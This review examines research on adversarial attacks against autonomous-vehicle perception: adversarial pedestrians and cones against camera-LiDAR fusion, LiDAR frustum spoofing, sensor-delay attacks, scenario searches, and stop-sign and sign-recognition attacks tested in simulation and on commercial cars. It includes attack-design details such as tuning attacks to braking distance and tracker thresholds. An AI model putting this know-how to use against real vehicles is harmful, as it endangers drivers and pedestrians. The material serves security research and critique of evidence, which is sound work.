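Two more recent papers apply the idea to newer models. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-OBJ*, need only the detectors' boxes and confidence scores. A language model edits two short text descriptions of a pedestrian, one for shape and carried items and one for appearance. A generator turns the text into a 3D figure, and a simulation inserts the figure into nuScenes images and scans. The search keeps an edit if it lowers:

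L = L_attack + 0.1 · L_natural + 0.1 · L_views

L_attack measures how far the detectors' confidence exceeds their thresholds. L_natural penalises figures that differ from real pedestrians in size and LiDAR shape, and L_views penalises uneven results across four viewing angles.

The team tested the detectors YOLOv10x, which uses only the camera, and MambaFusion, which uses both the camera and LiDAR. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each detector missed the pedestrian.

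| Generated pedestrian | Camera detector | Fusion detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 5.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| Random edits | 14.1 | 35.0 | 13.9 |
| Optimised on camera detector | 78.0 | 23.0 | 20.3 |
| Optimised on fusion detector | 15.0 | 87.0 | 13.7 |
| Optimised on both | 68.0 | 96.0 | 64.0 |

Without optimisation, both detectors missed the pedestrian in 1% of trials, as expected if their failures were independent (0.05 × 0.20). With random edits, both missed it in 13.9% of trials, compared with about 5% if failures were independent. The fusion detector missed the pedestrian in almost every trial where the camera detector did, probably because some edits gave the pedestrian an unusual appearance that neither detector recognised.

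Fusion did resist the pedestrian optimised on the camera detector alone. The camera detector missed it in 78% of trials, but the fusion detector missed it in only 23%, close to the 20% for an ordinary generated pedestrian. The camera detector still found 85% of the pedestrians optimised on the fusion detector, so a vehicle running a separate camera detector alongside the fused one would have had a warning in most of those cases.

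Li and colleagues measured the 64% joint rate under conditions that favoured the attacker. They computed a new pedestrian for each of 50 frames, using up to 800 detector queries per frame, and tested it at the same four angles used in the search. The pedestrians stood 5 to 15 m from the car, and the team did not physically build any of them. There is some evidence that they work in other settings, since 58.9% still escaped both detectors when the team moved them to KITTI scenes without further optimisation.

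The language model contributed little to the result, because a greedy search, which always takes the best available edit, reached 61.2% with the same number of queries. The paper's comparison with earlier attacks is also unreliable. It gives MSF-ADV a success rate of 18.6% on the camera detector and 20.9% on both detectors at once, but the joint rate cannot be higher than the rate for either detector alone.

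In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) attempted a harder attack in one respect, computing a single traffic cone for each detector and testing it in scenes not used in the search. They represent the cone as many small, flat discs. The discs' colours affect the camera image, and their positions affect both the image and the LiDAR points. The attack has full access to the detector. It can move each disc by up to 10 cm and change each colour value by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the cone can look clearly repainted.

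The table gives success rates on two fusion detectors. An attack succeeds if it lowers the detector's confidence for a cone from 0.3 or higher to below 0.3. Cui and colleagues also rebuilt MSF-ADV for these detectors, with one shape for all scenes and a fixed surface pattern.

| Change to the cone | BEVFusion (%) | DeepInteraction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSF-ADV, shape only | 3.0 | 72.5 |
| AdvMTO, colour only | 22.9 | 100 |
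| AdvMTO, shape only | 60.2 | 33.8 |
| AdvMTO, colour and shape | 80.7 | 100 |

MSF-ADV's adversarial shapes hid the cone from BEVFusion in only 3% of cases, but AdvMTO's shape changes hid it in 60.2%, so the 3% result reflects a weak attack more than a strong defence. The threshold also helps the attacker on BEVFusion, whose average confidence for an unaltered cone was only 0.44. The combined changes lowered BEVFusion's confidence to 0.18, while DeepInteraction's fell much further, from 0.54 to 0.02.

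Fusion detectors often combine several recent LiDAR scans, which can distort tests that alter just one. BEVFusion uses the current scan and nine earlier ones. When Cui and colleagues inserted an ordinary cone into only the current scan, BEVFusion detected it with an average confidence of 0.33, compared with 0.44 when they simulated it correctly in all ten. Inserting the cone into one scan therefore made it harder to detect even without an attack. All of these tests were digital, so they do not show whether someone could make an adversarial cone that works on the road.

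### False points that agree with the camera

An attacker can also get past fusion by placing false LiDAR points in the same direction as a real object that the camera sees. A camera measures direction well but cannot directly measure distance. A 2D box around a car therefore corresponds to a frustum, a region of space that widens as it extends from the camera through the box. An object of suitable size anywhere in that region can look consistent with the image.

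In Hallyburton and colleagues' frustum attack, the attacker uses laser spoofing to put a cluster of false points in front of or behind a real car, in line with the camera. The attacker needs to know the car's approximate position but doesn't need access to the perception software. A random cluster of points worked about as well as one that traced the outline of a car.

The matching rule for finished detections shows how much room this leaves. If a LiDAR box slides along the camera's line of sight, its centre stays at the same place in the image, while its width and height shrink in proportion to distance. For a car at distance d and a false box at a greater distance d′, the overlap is roughly:

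IoU ≈ (d / d′)²

With a threshold of 0.5, the rule accepts any d′ between 0.71 and 1.41 times d. The camera's box for a car 20 m away would therefore match a false LiDAR box anywhere from 14 m to 28 m away. A stricter threshold narrows this range but rejects more correct matches when the boxes are slightly inaccurate.

The attack can create a phantom, hide the real car or make it appear to be somewhere else. The real car can appear displaced because some cascades allow only one 3D box for each camera box, so if the LiDAR network outputs the false position, it drops the real one. Making a car appear closer can cause emergency braking, and making it appear farther away can cause a collision.

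Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* evaluated eight algorithms and found all of them significantly vulnerable. Three used LiDAR alone, and five combined it with a camera through cascades, learned features or finished detections. The evaluation covered more than 75 million attack scenarios, and the team also tested whether the attack was feasible with real spoofing hardware. The attack also evaded three defences designed for LiDAR spoofing.

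The frustum attack relies on laser spoofing, so it has the same limits. It needs a compact cluster of false points at a chosen distance, but many newer LiDARs randomize their pulse timing, which scatters false points by metres along the beams. The scattered points would therefore still line up with the real car in the image, but they would be much less likely to form a convincing second car.

### When a fused model relies on one sensor

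A fusion model can use data from two sensors and still depend mainly on one. Cui and colleagues tested this by showing the altered cone to one sensor and the ordinary cone to the other. The table gives the average confidence for the cone.

| Camera data | LiDAR data | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Altered | Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary | Altered | 0.24 | 0.37 |
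| Altered | Altered | 0.18 | 0.02 |

DeepInteraction almost stopped detecting the cone when the camera image changed, even though the LiDAR data still contained an ordinary cone. The colour-only attack, which left the LiDAR data untouched, succeeded in every case on this model. BEVFusion relied more on LiDAR and resisted the camera attack much better. Knowing that a car uses fusion therefore isn't enough to predict whether a camera attack will work on it.

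Camera-radar systems can also be more vulnerable through one sensor than the other. Zhou and colleagues tested five models and found that disturbing the camera image did much more harm than disturbing the radar data. They attribute this to the models' strong reliance on detailed camera features and to the filters that these models commonly apply to sparse radar data. The filters limit the damage from false radar data but also limit how much correct radar data can help when the camera fails.

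Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues changed only the timing of the data in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. Their attack, DejaVu, lets someone with access to the car's internal network pass off a genuine but old LiDAR scan or camera image as a current one. The table gives mAP for cars when one or both sensors lag by a single frame.

| Delay | MVXNet, KITTI | BEVFusion, nuScenes |
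|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera, one frame | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| LiDAR, one frame | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both, one frame | 9.7 | 9.6 |

A one-frame LiDAR delay cut MVXNet's car mAP by 88.5%, while even a five-frame camera delay had almost no effect. MVXNet evidently did not use the current image to correct the old scan. The same LiDAR delay lowered pedestrian mAP from 87.6 to 34.2.

The model may have reported many of the cars in slightly outdated positions, so an 88.5% loss of mAP does not mean that it missed 88.5% of them. KITTI's LiDAR records about ten scans per second, so at 36 km/h the test car moves about 1 m between scans, and a parked car ahead appears 1 m out of place in the older scan. As in the earlier example of a shifted box, a 1 m error lowers the IoU to about 0.6, below KITTI's usual threshold of 0.7 for cars.

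Old data seem to cause more of the damage than misalignment between the sensors, which is the explanation Shahriar and colleagues give. If misalignment were the main problem, delaying both sensors equally should have restored much of the accuracy. Instead, BEVFusion's mAP fell further, from 30.5 to 9.6.

It is also odd that BEVFusion's car mAP stayed at 30.5 whether the LiDAR lagged by one frame or five, since a scan from five frames ago should be much further out of date. The experiment may not have delayed the nuScenes data as intended, so the MVXNet result is more convincing.

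The test also mainly shows which sensor determines the box's position. In a separate test of a tracking model, a three-frame camera delay lowered tracking accuracy by 73%, while LiDAR delays did little harm. The team acknowledges that it did not test the attack on a physical vehicle, where varying network delays could make the attack harder to control.

### How few studies test fusion

Only seven of the 48 studies in the review by Khan and colleagues cover attacks on sensor fusion. Five of these concern detecting objects, and two concern estimating the vehicle's own location. In some of the seven, the attack disturbs only one sensor and relies on the fusion software to spread the error.

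Sixteen of the 48 studies propose fusion as a defence, but the review found no experiments in them showing that it would stop the attack in question. Khan and colleagues think many researchers assume fusion is secure because it adds redundancy. They also point to practical obstacles, since attacking several sensors together requires precise synchronisation and expertise in several fields, and academic researchers seldom have access to commercial fusion software.

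They propose projecting an infrared image for the camera while injecting matching points into the LiDAR, so that both sensors record the same phantom pedestrian. Like much of the work they criticise, they did not test the attack physically. They pasted a pedestrian into a KITTI image and added points to the LiDAR scan. The model detected the phantom with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene.

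The simulation assumes the attacker has already solved the physical problems. Sunlight and distance weaken an infrared projection, filters in automotive cameras block much of the light, and a strong beam can saturate the image sensor. The false LiDAR points must also arrive at exactly the right time. Khan and colleagues list these limits and do not claim the attack would work on a road.

Khan and Hasan repeated the simulation in 400 KITTI scenes, with phantoms 20 to 40 m ahead. The model accepted 342 of the 400 phantoms (85.5%), including 88% of the vehicles and 83% of the pedestrians. The final detector was PointPillars, which normally uses only LiDAR. In earlier work, copied LiDAR points alone had fooled PointPillars in over 80% of scans. Khan and Hasan report no test with only the false LiDAR points, so the false camera image may have contributed little or nothing to their result.

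## Can an ordinary scene defeat perception without a crafted pattern?

A perception model can fail on a scene that contains only normal cars and people. To look for such scenes, testers describe a scene with a list of settings θ, such as the position and heading of each car, the lighting and the weather. A renderer R turns the settings into a camera image, or a LiDAR simulator turns them into a scan. The search is then:

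maximise over θ: L( f(R(θ)), y(θ) )

The correct answer y now depends on θ, because moving a car also moves its correct box.

This search space is much smaller than that of a pixel attack. A Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million colour values, while the positions and headings of ten cars take only 30 numbers. Searching the smaller space takes less computation, but the search can't add up thousands of tiny, independent changes, which is what makes FGSM so effective. Moving a car alters thousands of pixels together, and only in ways that a real scene could. Failures should therefore be harder to find, but reproducing them doesn't require printing a pattern or tampering with a sensor.

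### Searching with a differentiable renderer

Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, adapted the gradient attacks to scene settings. They used a renderer whose output changes smoothly with its settings, so that the chain rule gives the effect of each setting on the loss:

θ_(k+1) = θ_k + α · sign( (∂R/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇ₓL )

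∇ₓL is the gradient FGSM uses, and ∂R/∂θ describes how each pixel changes with each setting. The team applied the method to SqueezeDet, a small camera detector, on synthetic street scenes modelled on KITTI.

| Settings changed | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 99.4 |
| One of colour, weather, foliage, position, rotation or shape | 98.2 to 99.7 |
| Rotation and shape | 98.7 |
| Position and rotation | 82.0 |
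| Position and shape | 80.8 |
| Position, rotation and shape | 65.9 |

No single change did much harm, so a test that varies one setting at a time would have found almost nothing. However, recall stayed at 100% in every combination. The attack targeted the detector's confidence scores, so it probably pushed correct boxes below false ones in the ranking without removing them. A vehicle that discards low-scoring boxes could still miss a car this way, and in one example image the detector fails to report a grey car in the foreground. The results do not measure how often that happens.

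The failures were also fairly specific to SqueezeDet. On the same images, the mAP of a YOLOv3 detector fell only from 91.3 to 87.5.

A further experiment, this time on image classifiers, casts doubt on whether gradients help much in such a small search space. Jain and colleagues rotated and slightly deformed 3D models of objects such as buses and boats. Their best gradient search lowered one classifier's accuracy from 98.6% to 48.5%. Trying five evenly spaced rotations of up to 43° and keeping one that fooled the classifier lowered it to 27.4%. They call this sampling inefficient because it needs five attempts per image, but their gradient searches also took five steps. They did not try sampling on the detector, so the detector result may understate how many harmful scenes exist.

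### Random scenes and deliberately hard ones

Domain randomisation draws the settings at random to produce training images. A detector trained on enough variation should then treat real images as one more variant. *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018) gives up photorealism so that the network learns to focus on the relevant features.

Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Domain Randomization*, added the structure of a street. Their generator draws a scenario s, such as a suburban road with four lanes, then global settings g, then the lanes and pavements c, and finally the objects o on them:

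p(I, s, g, c, o) = p(I | s, g, c, o) · Π p(o_j | c_i) · Π p(c_i | g) · p(g | s) · p(s)

I is the rendered image. Under the term p(o_j | c_i), cars appear in lanes and pedestrians on pavements, whereas plain randomisation places objects anywhere. The table gives the same detector's AP for vehicles on real KITTI images, at an IoU threshold of 0.7, after training on different data. The "hard" category includes small and heavily hidden cars.

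| Training data | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomisation, 25,000 images | 56.8 | 38.0 | 23.9 |
| Structured randomisation, 25,000 images | 69.6 | 65.8 | 52.5 |
| BDD100K, 70,000 real images | 59.7 | 54.3 | 45.6 |
| KITTI, 6,000 real images | 85.1 | 88.3 | 88.8 |

The survey by Ding and colleagues lists this method under adversarial generation, but the method gets no feedback from the detector and does not look for failures. Its results are still relevant to ordinary scenes. When trained on BDD100K, another real driving dataset, the detector reached only about half the AP on hard cars that it reached when trained on KITTI, although nobody had chosen the test images to fool it. Some of that gap may come from different box-drawing conventions in the two datasets.

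Prakash and colleagues attribute the poor result of plain randomisation to its lack of context, because a distant car covers so few pixels that the detector has to use the surrounding road to detect it. If they are right, a detector that has learned to rely on context may also miss a small car in an unusual place.

Khirodkar, Yoo and Kitani (2018), in *VADRA*, made the randomisation adversarial:

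min over h, max over D: E[ d( h(x_θ), y_θ ) ], with θ drawn from D

Here h is the model in training, x_θ and y_θ are the rendered image and its label, d is the error, and D is the distribution of scenes. A second learner, the policy, adjusts D by trial and error to produce scenes that the model gets wrong. (The reward printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would favour easy scenes, but this is probably a misprint.)

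For object detection, the policy learned to place objects far from the camera. This is a sensible way to produce difficult training data, but it is less useful for finding dangerous failures because it mostly confirms that small objects are hard to detect. A search that rewards only error gives no extra reward for a missed car at 15 m over one at 80 m.

### Making the search obey traffic rules

An unrestricted search can also succeed by producing scenes that could not exist. In *Semantically Adversarial Driving Scenario Generation with Explicit Knowledge Integration*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2021) built SAG, a generator that applies traffic rules during the search.

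SAG represents a scene as a tree. It divides the area into four wherever a region contains more than one object, and continues until each region holds one object or none. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code z and reconstructs it, learned such trees from the vehicle positions in a real driving dataset. The search then alternates between two steps. It first changes z to make the segmentation worse. It then edits the decoded scene until it satisfies the rules, and moves z towards a code that produces the corrected version:

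z′ = arg min over u: L_rules(u) + ½‖u − z‖²

L_rules is the mismatch between the decoded scene and its corrected version, and the second term keeps the new code close to the old one. The three rules in the driving test were that roads follow a given layout, vehicles face the direction of their lane, and vehicles stay close together but keep a certain distance apart.

The team simulated LiDAR scans of a highway and an intersection and tested four segmentation networks, using only the networks' outputs. Within 100 iterations, an attack that moved individual points had almost no effect, while searches over vehicle positions quickly lowered vehicle IoU. This supports the argument about search spaces, at least for attackers without access to gradients.

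A position search without rules sometimes did more damage than SAG, but it produced overlapping cars. SAG broke the rules far less often, but the published violation rate counts only the rules on road layout and lane direction, so it does not directly measure overlaps.

The next table shows how well the attacks transferred. The figures are vehicle IoU in per cent, and each range covers attacks computed on the other networks.

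| Network under attack | Moved points | SAG scenes |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 95.1 to 95.4 | 50.7 to 60.6 |
| SqueezeSegV3 | 90.3 to 91.6 | 68.8 to 76.8 |
| PolarSeg | 93.2 to 93.6 | 85.4 to 87.7 |
| Cylinder3D | 95.3 to 95.6 | 89.2 to 91.8 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that SAG's scenes transfer strongly, which is true for PointNet++ but much less so for Cylinder3D. The comparison also gives SAG an advantage, because moving points keeps the original arrangement of cars, while SAG builds a new one and its third rule makes the scenes more crowded. Crowded scenes may be harder for every network, even without a search. Testing the networks on random scenes that obey the same rules would separate the effect of crowding from that of the search.

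Cai (2024), in *Acceleration method for generating perception failure scenarios based on editing Markov process*, avoided impossible scenes in a simpler way. He simulated an underground car park where other cars choose among permitted routes at each junction, and changed only how often they chose each route. Although the traffic moves, Cai counted failures frame by frame.

The detector was a BEVFusion model trained on the simulated car park. It missed at least one car in 1.33% of frames with normal traffic and in 2.72% after a network had learned which route choices tend to precede failures. At two frames per second, that is about 48 frames in half an hour rising to 98. Neighbouring frames are similar, so these may represent only a few separate events. The increase depended on training the network only on cars within 20 m of the test vehicle in the last 7.5 seconds before each failure. When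 the network was trained on every car over the full 10 seconds, the rate was 1.25%, no higher than with normal traffic.

Training the detector on frames from the altered traffic, instead of the same number of normal frames, reduced the rate in normal traffic from 1.33% to 0.89%. The gain is modest, but it suggests the search had found weaknesses that also matter in everyday driving.

### Could the scene really occur?

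A generated scene can be unrealistic because the arrangement could not occur, or because the rendered frame differs from what a real sensor would record. Ding and colleagues warn in their survey that passing difficult but unrealistic tests is useless. They suggest adding constraints or keeping the generated scenes statistically close to recorded traffic.

Both remedies can exclude scenes that matter. SAG's rule on lane direction rules out a car that has spun round after a crash, which is possible and may well be hard to recognise. Staying close to recorded traffic can exclude the scenes that testers most want, because they are rare in the recordings. A realistic scene may also be so rare that it adds little to the overall risk.

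Jain and colleagues asked 30 people to rate the realism of their changes to rendered frames on a scale from 1 to 10. The driving scenes averaged 4.74 and the single objects 6.35. The team attributes the driving scenes' lower score to poor rendering, which means the detector may also have reacted partly to rendering faults.

An automatic measure, the Fréchet inception distance, gave the opposite ranking. It compares the statistics of two sets of images, and a lower value means they are more alike. The distance was 0.10 for the driving scenes and between about 4 and 32 for most classes of object. The team compared the altered images with the images the search started from. A low distance therefore shows that the search changed little, but the images may still look unrealistic because faults common to both sets would not raise it.

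A stronger check is to compare rendered frames with photographs of the same scene, as Yuan and Zhang did for printed patches. The pose-search papers described here report no such comparison, so nobody knows how many of the failures they found would also occur with real cars parked in the same positions.

Recent generative models can replace part of the renderer. In the diffusion model of Bouras and colleagues, the label map fixes the arrangement of the scene, so the attack changes only how surfaces appear in the scan. CENet performed poorly on the generated scans even without an attack, which suggests that they were still far from real ones.

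Agent-OBJ inserts generated pedestrians into real recorded frames, and some of the fusion detector's misses before any optimisation may be due to the quality of those figures. Li and colleagues suggest that world models, networks that learn to predict how a scene develops, could produce varied and photorealistic test cases.

### Weather, sensor noise and unfamiliar objects

Perception can also fail when conditions differ from the training data, which is called distribution shift. Li and colleagues applied simulated disturbances to nuScenes images and tested FCOS3D and PGD-Det, the two camera detectors they had attacked digitally. They chose the strength of each disturbance at random from five levels. The table gives the mAP.

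| Condition | FCOS3D | PGD-Det |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 29.8 | 31.7 |
| Snow | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Rain | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| Fog | 18.0 | 17.5 |
| Sunlight | 27.3 | 30.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Uniform noise | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Impulse noise | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Motion blur | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| Objects rescaled | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Objects rotated | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| Objects sheared | 21.6 | 23.6 |

Simulated snow lowered the mAP of both detectors about as much as the C&W attack, which reduced it to 2.6 and 2.7. But C&W was limited to changes of five brightness levels, while snow can cover large parts of an image. The noise must also have been much stronger than the attack, because small random noise barely affects a detector. These results show that a detector can fail without an attacker, but not that bad weather can cause the failure with as small a change as a computed attack.

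It is also unclear how closely the simulated conditions match real ones. The results combine all five strengths, so readers cannot tell whether light snow is already a problem or whether a blizzard accounts for most of the loss. Some of the changes to objects are also artificial. Real cars are not sheared, and enlarging a car in the image makes it look closer, so a camera detector that judges distance partly by size may reasonably misjudge its position.

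None of these changes introduces an unfamiliar object. Li and colleagues count unfamiliar objects as a form of distribution shift and illustrate them with images from CODA, a dataset of unusual real road scenes, but they did not test the detectors on CODA. They also describe an earlier benchmark with 27 types of corruption, including some that their own test leaves out, such as misaligned sensors.

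Real crashes show that perception can fail without an attacker or a crafted pattern. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian.

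In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The conditions included sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Opening an investigation does not establish that perception caused the crashes. But sunlight was the mildest disturbance in Li and colleagues' test and reduced the detectors' mAP by only 3% to 8%, so simulated sunlight may be a poor guide to the effect of real glare.

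## When does a failure in single frames become a driving failure?

Researchers disagree about how often perception errors change the way a vehicle drives. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that such errors rarely stay isolated, because planning and control act directly on the output of perception and can amplify its mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that some errors make no difference, such as missing a car in the next lane while the vehicle drives straight. Their benchmark can't settle the question, because it runs the attacks only on detectors and tests the driving separately, with other cars that try to cause a collision.

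To find out when a single-frame failure becomes a driving failure, researchers have to test the attack on the whole vehicle, including the tracker, the planner and the brakes. The test also has to be closed-loop, meaning each action of the vehicle changes what its sensors record next.

### What a tracker filters out

A tracker usually ignores an error in a single frame. It starts a track, its record of one object, only after the detector has found the object in H consecutive frames, and it deletes the track only after R consecutive misses. Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, Autoware uses 3 and 5, and one tracker from the research literature uses 4 and 40. With any of these settings, a phantom that lasts one frame never becomes a track, and a tracked car that the detector misses once keeps its track.

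At 20 frames per second, six consecutive misses last 0.3 seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels 4 m in that time. Forty consecutive misses last two seconds, and the car travels 27 m.

An attacker can hide an object by preventing the tracker from starting a track or by getting an existing track deleted. Prevention is easier. With Apollo's settings, the tracker starts a track after four detections in a row and deletes it after six misses in a row. If an attack has a 50% chance of hiding a sign in each frame, independently of the other frames, then over 20 frames it has a 52% chance of preventing a track from starting but only a 12% chance of getting an existing one deleted. The attack therefore needs to work from the moment the sign becomes detectable.

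### The braking distance sets a deadline

A vehicle that brakes at a constant deceleration a from speed v needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

A car braking hard from 30 mph (13.4 m/s), at 6 m/s², stops in 13.4²/(2 × 6) ≈ 15 m. At a gentler 3.4 m/s², it stops in about 26 m.

| Speed | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

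The vehicle also needs time to start a track. Four frames at 20 frames per second add another 2.7 m at 30 mph.

If a vehicle at 30 mph isn't yet tracking a stop sign when it is 15 m from the stop line, it can't stop in time, even if it detects the sign perfectly from then on. Hiding the sign only within that distance achieves nothing, because the vehicle is already braking. A success rate averaged over all distances therefore includes frames that have no effect on whether the vehicle stops.

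### Stop-sign attacks in a simulated vehicle

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* was the first study to measure how stop-sign attacks affect driving. The team printed full-size altered signs and placed them at the roadside, where a real stop sign would be. They filmed the signs from the direction of travel at distances of 4 to 45 m and recorded how often each detector found them in each distance range. They then drove a simulated vehicle towards a stop sign, randomly deleting detections of the sign to match the measured rates. The vehicle used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller from OpenPilot. The team made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

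No attack made the vehicle cross the stop line. The next table gives the average share of frames in which each detector missed the sign. The first column is the attack success rate reported in the study, and the second is calculated from the study's detection rates for clean signs. SIB and FTE are the attacks from *Seeing isn't Believing* and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Attack and detector | Altered sign missed (%) | Clean sign missed (%) |
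|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2 | 66.4 |
| SIB, YOLOv3 | 53.1 | 44.5 |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0 | 26.0 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 0.0 |

Most of the attacks' apparent success came from signs the detector would have missed anyway. RP2's 71.2% success rate includes frames from beyond 20 m, where YOLOv2 never detected even a clean sign. RP2 itself added less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

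Whether a failure in single frames becomes a driving failure depends partly on the tracker and the braking distance. For example, the SIB attack hid a stop sign from YOLOv3 in 62% of frames at 20 to 25 m but in only 10% at 15 to 20 m, so a vehicle travelling at 30 mph was tracking the sign just before it had to brake.

The null result also applies to fewer settings than it seems to. When the team later compared these attacks with their own, they kept only the settings in which the vehicle always stopped for a clean sign. This excluded YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. The attack with the highest success rate was therefore tested fairly only at 25 mph.

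### Attacks designed around the vehicle

The team then redesigned the attacks, which they call SysAdv, in two ways. The first concerns the size of the sign in the image. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. For a car at constant speed v with a camera that takes η frames per second, the number of frames per pixel of sign width is

F′(s) = η · L · f / (v · s²)

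The camera therefore records four times as many frames with the sign around 30 pixels wide as with it around 60 pixels wide. Earlier attacks were trained on all sizes equally often. The second change limits training to the distances that matter, between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which the vehicle crossed the stop line.

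| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | New size distribution | New distance range | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

The two changes together raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average, while either one alone raised it by only 20 to 28. Per-frame success was a poor predictor of violations. The redesigned sign for YOLOv5 fooled the detector in 62% of frames and caused a violation in every run at 35 mph, while the original RP2 sign fooled YOLOv2 in 71% of frames but caused no violations.

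Slower vehicles were harder to attack because they need less distance to stop. At 25 mph, the sign has to stay hidden until the vehicle is about 10 m away, but the redesigned YOLOv5 sign was hidden in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 m. The 10% violation rate in the table required an extra smoothness penalty, which improved the attack at close range and weakened it farther away.

Gentler braking also helps the attacker. The study tested the original FTE sign on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with all three tracker settings. No violations occurred when the vehicle braked at 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², violations occurred in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Some of these might have happened without an attack, because the vehicle needed 36 m to stop and YOLOv5 detected a clean sign in only a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 m. The study gives no results for clean signs at 3.4 m/s².

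The null result for stop signs does not extend to pedestrians. The team tested an existing adversarial T-shirt by digitally inserting its patches into real video. With the original patch, the simulated vehicle hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors. This rate rose from 7% at 25 mph to 53% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph. With the redesigned patch, the overall rate was 82%. The published results include no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so part of the 47% may reflect detectors that find pedestrians too late at higher speeds even without the patch.

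### Sign recognition in four commercial cars

These results come from a simulator, and the attackers had full access to the detector. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, then tested the sign recognition of four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. The cars' software is secret, so the team computed hiding attacks on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and hoped they would transfer to the cars. The team used RP2, SIB and FTE on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs.

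One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits, and one recognises both. These five pairs of car and sign, combined with three attacks and two substitute models, gave 30 combinations. The team drove past each sign three times and counted the attack as successful if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it.

The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations and never in the other 28, so its overall success rate was 6.7%. Transfer attacks in the original papers averaged 51.6%.

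| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper (%) | Success on the commercial cars (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9 | 10 |
| SIB | 46.1 | 10 |
| FTE | 89.8 | 0 |

FTE had by far the best record against academic models, and its inventors had also fooled a commercial car with it, but it failed on all four cars tested here. The only two successes, one with RP2 and one with SIB, were against stop-sign recognition in the same car. No attack fooled that car's speed-limit recognition. Success against academic models is evidently a poor guide to which commercial systems an attack will fool.

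The gap between 6.7% and 51.6% reflects more than transfer, because the older figures are calculated per frame and the new one per whole drive past a sign. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. That estimate assumes one car model represents its whole brand, which seems optimistic.

### Cars that remember where a sign was

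Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after it disappeared from view. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. In every test, those three cars still reacted as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars cleared the sign from memory only when they passed its position, however long that took. The team calls this spatial memorisation.

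Memorisation makes signs harder to hide. A car that recognises a stop sign for one second at 40 m will keep displaying it, even if the attack hides the sign perfectly from then on. Memorisation also makes appearing attacks easier, since one brief false detection can be enough to make the car keep displaying a sign that isn't there.

The team expresses this in two formulas. They divide the distance d at which the car can detect a clean sign into n equal ranges and measure the per-frame success rate f_i in each. If the car needs a time t to memorise a sign and drives at speed v, it has d/(vt) chances to do so on the way. The success rates for a whole approach are then:

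Hiding: Π f_i^(d/(nvt))

Appearing: 1 − Π (1 − f_i)^(d/(nvt))

With five chances and f = 50% everywhere, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%, although the average over frames is 50% for both.

For older attacks with full access to the detector, the hiding formula gives success rates well below the per-frame rates. RP2 falls from 56.8% to 6.6%, FTE from 47.5% to 5.2% and SIB from 87.1% to 45.1%. Measured per frame, SIB's hiding attack was about three times as effective as its appearing attack, but the formulas give 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. Some refinements also seem to add little under the formulas. One design raised an appearing attack's per-frame success by 22 points but its success over a whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

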